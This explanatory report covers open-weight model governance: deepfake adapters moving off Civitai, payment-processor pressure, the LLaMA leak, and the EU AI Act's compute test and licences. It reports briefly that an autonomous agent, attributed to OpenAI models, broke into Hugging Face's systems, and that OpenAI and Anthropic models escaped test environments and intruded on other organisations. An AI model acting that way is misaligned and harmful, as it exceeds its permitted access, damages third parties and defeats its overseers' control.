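Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before it deleted them. Its users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Within weeks they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number of models Hawkins and colleagues had counted under the "Celebrity" tag. At a quarter of a gigabyte each, all 5,000 would fit on a two-terabyte drive.

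Others moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site with its own image generator. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025. Payment pressure had reached the models' new host, as complaints to the card networks had reached spam sellers who switched banks. But some members of deepfake forums turned to ordinary file-sharing services, according to *It Takes a Forum* (2026). Models may be harder to find on these services, which don't depend on image models for their income.

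The largest refuge was CivArchive, which preserves access to models other sites have removed and publishes no content policy. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight repositories for image models whose descriptions advertised something the major sites prohibit or restrict, from sexual content to copyright infringement. They found 23,947, including 8,318 on CivArchive, counting copies on different sites separately. About 12 per cent of the harmful models remained available on CivArchive after their original sites had banned them.

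CivArchive mostly stores descriptions and links, and its upload guide tells people to store the files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching for suspicious words would miss them. Hugging Face could still use the links on CivArchive to find the accounts and close a few hundred of them. The owners could open new accounts, but they would have to upload everything again.

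The people who make these models object when others copy them. Four developers filled their model descriptions with 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases, which might get a copied page removed from a site with strict political moderation. The phrases also made copies easy to find with a search engine.

Hugging Face removed some of its deepfake tools after journalists wrote about them in 2025. In June 2026 Transformer found that the site still hosted many others, including tools for making nude images of members of Congress and of women who had become famous as teenagers. None of the tools had an age restriction. Most of the users Transformer had identified a year earlier still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

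### Did people make fewer deepfakes?

When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. Nobody has published a measurement of this. The fall in Buzz purchases does not isolate the effect, because it includes everyone who stopped buying, whatever they had been making.

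The closest study, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), concerns two other events that spring. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider withdrew its service. The study examined whether activity then fell on three other forums.

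For each forum they built a "synthetic control", a forecast of what would have happened without the two events. To build it, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forum, weighted so that the mixture closely matched the deepfake section before 28 April. They then compared the mixture with the deepfake section over the next 23 weeks.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly difference from forecast |
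|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 (could be chance) |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 (could be chance) |

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86 per cent asked for a deepfake. Most targets were private people, whom the posters described as girlfriends, colleagues or classmates.

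The increases are strong evidence against the hope that a new law and the loss of a leading site would reduce deepfakes everywhere. They are weaker evidence that the two events caused the growth. Activity on Website A had begun to rise in March, and 4chan had been offline for eleven days in April. Because there were so few other 4chan sections to compare, a result that extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. Better and cheaper image tools could also have made deepfakes grow faster than other pornography. Civitai's ban fell within the 23 weeks, but the study cannot separate its effect from other causes.

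Wang and colleagues found only 935 models advertising the likeness of a real person across all eight sites by the end of May 2026, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai alone. The difference may not reflect an equally large drop in the number of models, because the two studies searched very differently. Hawkins and colleagues listed every model with a particular tag. Wang and colleagues used ten search terms for each kind of harm and kept only models whose descriptions clearly advertised it, so they would have missed the files without descriptions.

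The same study found that 79 per cent of the harmful models CivArchive added in April 2025 came from Civitai on a single day, 24 April, the day after Civitai changed its rules. Wang and colleagues interpret this as developers moving their models. A bulk import by the archive's operators would produce the same pattern, and would better explain why it happened in one day. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, though the count may leave out models that Civitai later deleted.

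The ban probably made deepfake models harder for casual users to find, since Civitai had put them in one searchable place with previews and instructions. But requests for deepfakes and responses to them were still available on the site in early 2026, according to an MIT Technology Review report that Biometric Update cites.

### What a repository can do

A repository has more ways to intervene than deleting files, and each has an obvious limit.

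| Action | What it achieves | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an upload | Keeps a model off the site | The uploader can disguise it or go elsewhere |
| Restrict access | Deters casual users and records who downloads | Anyone with access can pass on a copy |
| Remove a file | Stops new downloads from that page | Anyone who has the file can upload it again |
| Warn downloaders | Helps people avoid a faulty or unlawful model | People who want the model ignore the warning |
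| Scan for malicious code | Protects the downloader's computer | Does not detect what pictures a model makes |

To stop repeated uploads, a site can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from every byte of each file it removes and reject any later file with the same code. This takes little computation and identifies exact copies accurately. But a tiny change to a single weight changes the fingerprint without visibly changing the pictures the model generates.

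A more thorough check would be to load the adapter, generate some pictures and look for a known face. Software that recognises celebrities can help with actresses and politicians. It's of little use to a student whose classmate has trained an adapter on 20 photographs of her, because her face is not in the software's database.

Moderation effort still makes a large difference. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site meant for photorealistic images of minors. During the same period, the site hosted tens of thousands of models of adult women, which its rules allowed.

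Hugging Face has the most control over Spaces, the apps that people run on its servers, because it can switch them off. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited checked the images they produced, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Hugging Face could require such checks without tracking down copies of models that people have downloaded.

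### The leak of LLaMA

None of these actions affects a file that someone has already downloaded. Meta discovered this with LLaMA, its first widely used language model, which it announced in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan.

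The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the weights or helped people get them, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a popular download program. People kept exchanging the files, and by mid-March a programmer had published software that could run the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop.

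The requests had some effect. They made the weights harder to find on ordinary websites, and companies that cared about their legal position had reason to avoid an unlicensed copy. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially, which removed much of the reason to look for the leaked one.

Meta could at least claim copyright, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. When someone trains an adapter on a woman's face, she usually has no copyright in the file. The Take It Down Act lets her demand the removal of intimate images, but Transformer reported in June 2026 that neither the United States nor Britain had a law in force that explicitly banned distributing the tools used to make them. Britain had passed one but not yet brought it into effect. Until such laws apply, she depends largely on the repository's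 rules and its operators' willingness to enforce them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A site that so many people rely on can also spread harm to all of them. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

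Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, so the breach doesn't show that an outsider could have altered a model unnoticed.

Such an alteration could do a lot of damage. At one point users were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 100,000 times a day. If an attacker had replaced its files with a version containing a hidden flaw, that version would have reached many computers within a day.

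Fingerprints work better for verifying downloads than they do against deepfakes. A developer can publish the genuine file's fingerprint on its own website, and a downloader can check that the copy from Hugging Face matches. Any change to the file changes its fingerprint, so an attacker cannot evade the check by making a small change. But the check only protects people who perform it, and Nguyen and colleagues found little sign of such care in the public code they examined.

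Spreading models over many repositories would limit the damage from one breach and make it easier to restore a damaged file from another copy. But small repositories may have no security team. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and could repair its systems once for everyone. Someone who wants a deepfake model removed also benefits from having one large site to contact.

### Card companies as rule-makers

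Payment companies achieved in a few months what years of complaints about Civitai had not. The strongest objection to their role is that nobody elected them to decide what people may publish, and the people affected have little say in their decisions. By Civitai's account, the processors demanded the removal of all sexual content, most of which involved no real person and was legal in the United States. Better moderation would not have satisfied that demand. Civitai had no public body to appeal to, and its processor did not keep to the date it had announced.

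That account comes from a company that was losing money, and the processors may have had reasons that Civitai left out. But other signs suggest that processors' rules do not closely match how much harm a business does. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe processed payments for Civitai while refusing service to people who worked legally in the adult industry. The American Civil Liberties Union has complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Mastercard's rules for adult sites. Processors mainly want to avoid fines, fraud and bad publicity, and a lawful business can threaten their reputation as much as an abusive one.

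Defenders can reply that a private company should not have to profit from a business it considers harmful, and that victims should not have to wait for legislators. These arguments are persuasive for sexual deepfakes, where the problem is the lack of consent, but weak for removing drawings of Indiana Jones or adult images of people who do not exist.

Published rules, a notice period and an independent appeal would answer much of the objection without forcing processors to serve everyone. A law against distributing tools for making non-consensual sexual images would answer more of it, because courts could then decide which models the law covers, and processors could refuse service only to sites that break it. The law would still have to distinguish an adapter for making pornography from one that puts an actor into a harmless parody, even though the same file can often do both.

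Without some accountability, the pressure may also become less effective. In October 2025 Civitai announced a plan called "deCivitai", in which thousands of communities would run their own versions of the site, each with its own rules. The company wanted to prevent any payment processor, government or other gatekeeper from shutting them down. If the plan succeeds, a woman who wants an adapter that reproduces her likeness removed might have to write to hundreds of site owners, many of whom would have no card payments for a processor to cut off.

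## The European rule on who answers for a modified model

When someone modifies another company's AI model, the European Union's AI Act leaves most of the legal duties with the company that trained the base model. Nearly everyone who fine-tunes that model is exempt from them.

### What the Act asks of model developers

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

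The duties fall on the model's "provider", normally the developer that first makes it available in Europe. Publishing weights on a site such as Hugging Face counts as making the model available, and the provider is still the developer, not the site. When several parties train a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinated them. Covenant AI, rather than the people who contributed chips, would therefore probably be the provider of Covenant-72B.

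| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
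| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the partial exemption for open-source models on the grounds that a published model is already fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain.

To qualify as open-source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it without paying, and its developer must publish information about its design and use. Many open-weight models do not qualify. The Commission rejects licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence probably fails because it requires large inference providers to have an agreement with Moonshot. A Qwen model released under Apache 2.0 could qualify.

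The relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most advanced models could seriously harm public health, safety or security on a large scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the Commission can designate others. Publishing such a model lets outsiders look for dangers, but it does not oblige the developer to find or reduce them.

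A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission will not accept safeguards as the reason. This is sensible for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

The largest Chinese models, trained with about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, are above the threshold. Kimi K2 took 3.0×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2.

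### The one-third test

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A practical indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Take a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

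original training = 6 × (7×10⁹) × (15×10¹²) = 6.3×10²³ FLOP

one-third line = 2.1×10²³ FLOP

The small fine-tuning job from the first section, on 100 million tokens, took 4.2×10¹⁸ FLOP. The threshold is 50,000 times higher. To reach it, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would take a single H100 about 17 years, compared with three hours for the small job.

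If a modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission sets the line at a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for any other general-purpose model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this substitute is about a sixth of the line based on the original model's actual compute, but still nearly 8,000 times the compute used in the small job. The substitute is usually stricter, because most models in each class took more compute than the threshold for that class.

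A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the changes and the data used to make them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

Cursor is one of the few known companies that might qualify. It says it used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the Kimi K2.5 weights it started from, which is nine times the one-third threshold. The Commission also counts the compute used to train the original weights toward a modified model's total. If Kimi K2.5 took at least as much compute as Kimi K2, Composer 2's total would be at least 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. This assumes that Cursor offers the model in Europe and counts compute as the Commission does.

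The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test now and expects the number to grow. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Hobbyists have another reason not to worry, because the Act's definition of supplying a model covers only commercial activity, though that can include supplying a model for free.

### Why regulate so few people?

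A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that they should not be "unduly burdened" for small changes. A company that adapts a Qwen model to answer customers' questions could not describe the data Alibaba trained it on, and may have no staff who can test it for dangerous abilities. A developer that can pay for 10²⁵ FLOP can afford to document its training data and test its model for dangerous abilities.

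The authorities benefit too, because no agency could examine every derivative on Hugging Face, while only about ten companies make the most advanced models. These companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training has finished. The Commission can then ask questions while the developer still has the only copy.

The design still takes some account of small modifications. The Commission makes those who carry out large modifications responsible partly because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the risks they would add. This implies that the original developer should foresee the risks of smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would then have to test it roughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, by altering it as an attacker would.

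### What the test misses

Compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. People can strip a model's refusals in minutes. Even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model to try to restore filtered biology knowledge, they used only about 1/600 of the compute that the one-third test would require for a model of that size.

The Commission could argue that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, regardless of how much compute the modification used. The Commission's general wording allows this argument, because the one-third test is only an indicator. But the FAQ presents the test as the deciding condition, so a modifier who had relied on it would have a good defence.

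Distillation can also add a lot of ability with little compute. The Commission lets developers leave out the teacher's training when they count the compute behind a distilled model. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 needed only about 7.7×10²⁰ FLOP of further training. Four modifiers in a row could also each use 30 per cent of the original model's compute, together more than doubling the total, without any of them exceeding the threshold. Few people have the money to do that, so distillation is the more serious gap.

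The Act also applies to developers with no office, staff or property in Europe if they supply the European market, but it is harder to enforce against them because there is nobody there to question or fine. The open-source exemption makes this worse for smaller models, because it removes the duty to appoint a European representative. Developers of models with systemic risk still need one.

A foreign developer may instead exclude Europe from its licence. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider. The Commission can then hold a company in Europe responsible, though that company probably knows little about how the model was trained.

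Rules aimed at particular harms can cover some of the people the one-third test leaves out. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that, from 2 December 2026, recent amendments ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban does not depend on training compute. It should be easiest to apply to a website that generates such images for its users. It may be harder to apply to someone who only uploads an adapter, because an adapter is just one part of a working system.

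### The Commission's new powers

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Commission's new powers. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with less than €500 million in turnover is €15 million.

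A recall could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people already had. The Commission would have more effect if it acted before publication, or if hosts and repositories also removed the model.

A developer that released a model before 2 August 2025, as DeepSeek did with R1, has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect developers to retrain these models if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

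The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is small. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Forty people might manage to question ten large developers, but probably not everyone who modifies a model, which is another practical argument for leaving most modifiers alone.

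### Questions for Chinese developers, but no known penalties

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

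Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received them about copyright and training data. She confirmed that some of the recipients were Chinese companies but did not name them, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

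Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the Commission's requests for information about safety and copyright. The safety requests covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor models after release. An open-weight developer can answer the monitoring questions only for its own apps and API. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor discussed compliance informally with the AI Office. Open-source developers must also publish that summary, so the Commission can pursue them for failing to do so even when their models are well below the systemic-risk threshold.

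If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. The office is closest to further action against OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers of mostly closed models. In October the Commission asked both companies about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission said in response that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

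The Act has exemptions for research, and *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. A defence based on these exemptions would be weaker for a company that has published its weights for European users, because publication places the model on the market.

The other known European activity on Chinese open-weight models is scientific. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that the Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU's cybersecurity agency were testing such models in October. The research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and compares them with American and European ones. It has not negotiated special access with the developers. A Commission spokesperson described the work as research.

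The authorities need the developer to give them access before they can examine a closed model thoroughly, but they can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do without the developer's cooperation. The test results could then support a decision to designate the model as a systemic risk.

Acting on such a decision could be costly for European companies. LB.ua also reports that a leading German technology company was dropping the French developer Mistral for Chinese open models. If the Commission restricted those models, such companies would have to switch again, probably to American suppliers or a weaker European model.

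### Licences and use policies

A developer can try to use a contract to govern people who modify its model when the law does not regulate them. A licence can apply to someone who fine-tunes a model for three hours, in any country. Many developers also write an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model.

Most of the popular models have no such policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, a page describing the model, and 85 per cent stated a licence. Only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in the card or licence. Just over 61 per cent used permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. More popular models did not have noticeably fuller safety documentation than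 less popular ones.

The five main policies in the table all forbid much the same things, including causing harm, breaking the law and deceiving people, and each adds its own rules.

| Model | Where the policy appears | Example of an extra rule | Stated response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | In the licence | Make certain disclosures | End the licence |
| Gemma | In the terms of use | No sexually explicit content | Restrict use |
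| DeepSeek | In the developer's own licence | No military use | Restrict use |
| Qwen | On a separate page that model cards do not mention | Limits on high-risk uses | Warnings, removal and other steps |
| Stable Diffusion | In the licence | Limits on medical and legal uses | Restrict use |

The Qwen policy shows how little force these rules may have. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which does not make users' rights depend on a separate policy. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often override the policy. Users could also truthfully say they had never seen the policy, and American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Many people build on Qwen, so this affects a large share of those who modify models.

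Putting the policy inside the licence solves some of these problems. But most licences rely on copyright, which usually requires a human author, and it is unsettled whether a model's weights qualify. If they do not, the developer has to show that the user agreed to a contract. Whether the developer relies on copyright or contract, it must first discover the breach.

Enforcement also depends on the developer's willingness to act, because someone harmed by a modified model is normally not a party to the licence and cannot sue under it. A company that gains influence from wide use of its models may see little benefit in suing its own users.

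Contract terms seem most useful against identifiable companies that want to keep a good relationship with the developer, judging by the complaint about Cursor's use of Kimi and by Meta's attempts to contain the leaked LLaMA.

Developers can sometimes impose stronger use rules and still keep the AI Act's open-source relief. The Commission accepts licence terms that restrict seriously dangerous uses if the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate. The traditional definition of open-source software is less flexible and does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use. A licence with a narrow ban on developing biological weapons could therefore qualify for the relief, but one that charges large commercial users a fee would not.

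Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy, and a standard safety card that lists a model's parents and any models whose outputs helped train it. They also suggest that repositories ask people to acknowledge the safety information before downloading, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. A required click would make it easier to prove that the first downloader had agreed to the terms. It would help less with later users, who may never see those terms, since *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 57 per cent of adapters on Hugging Face stated no licence.
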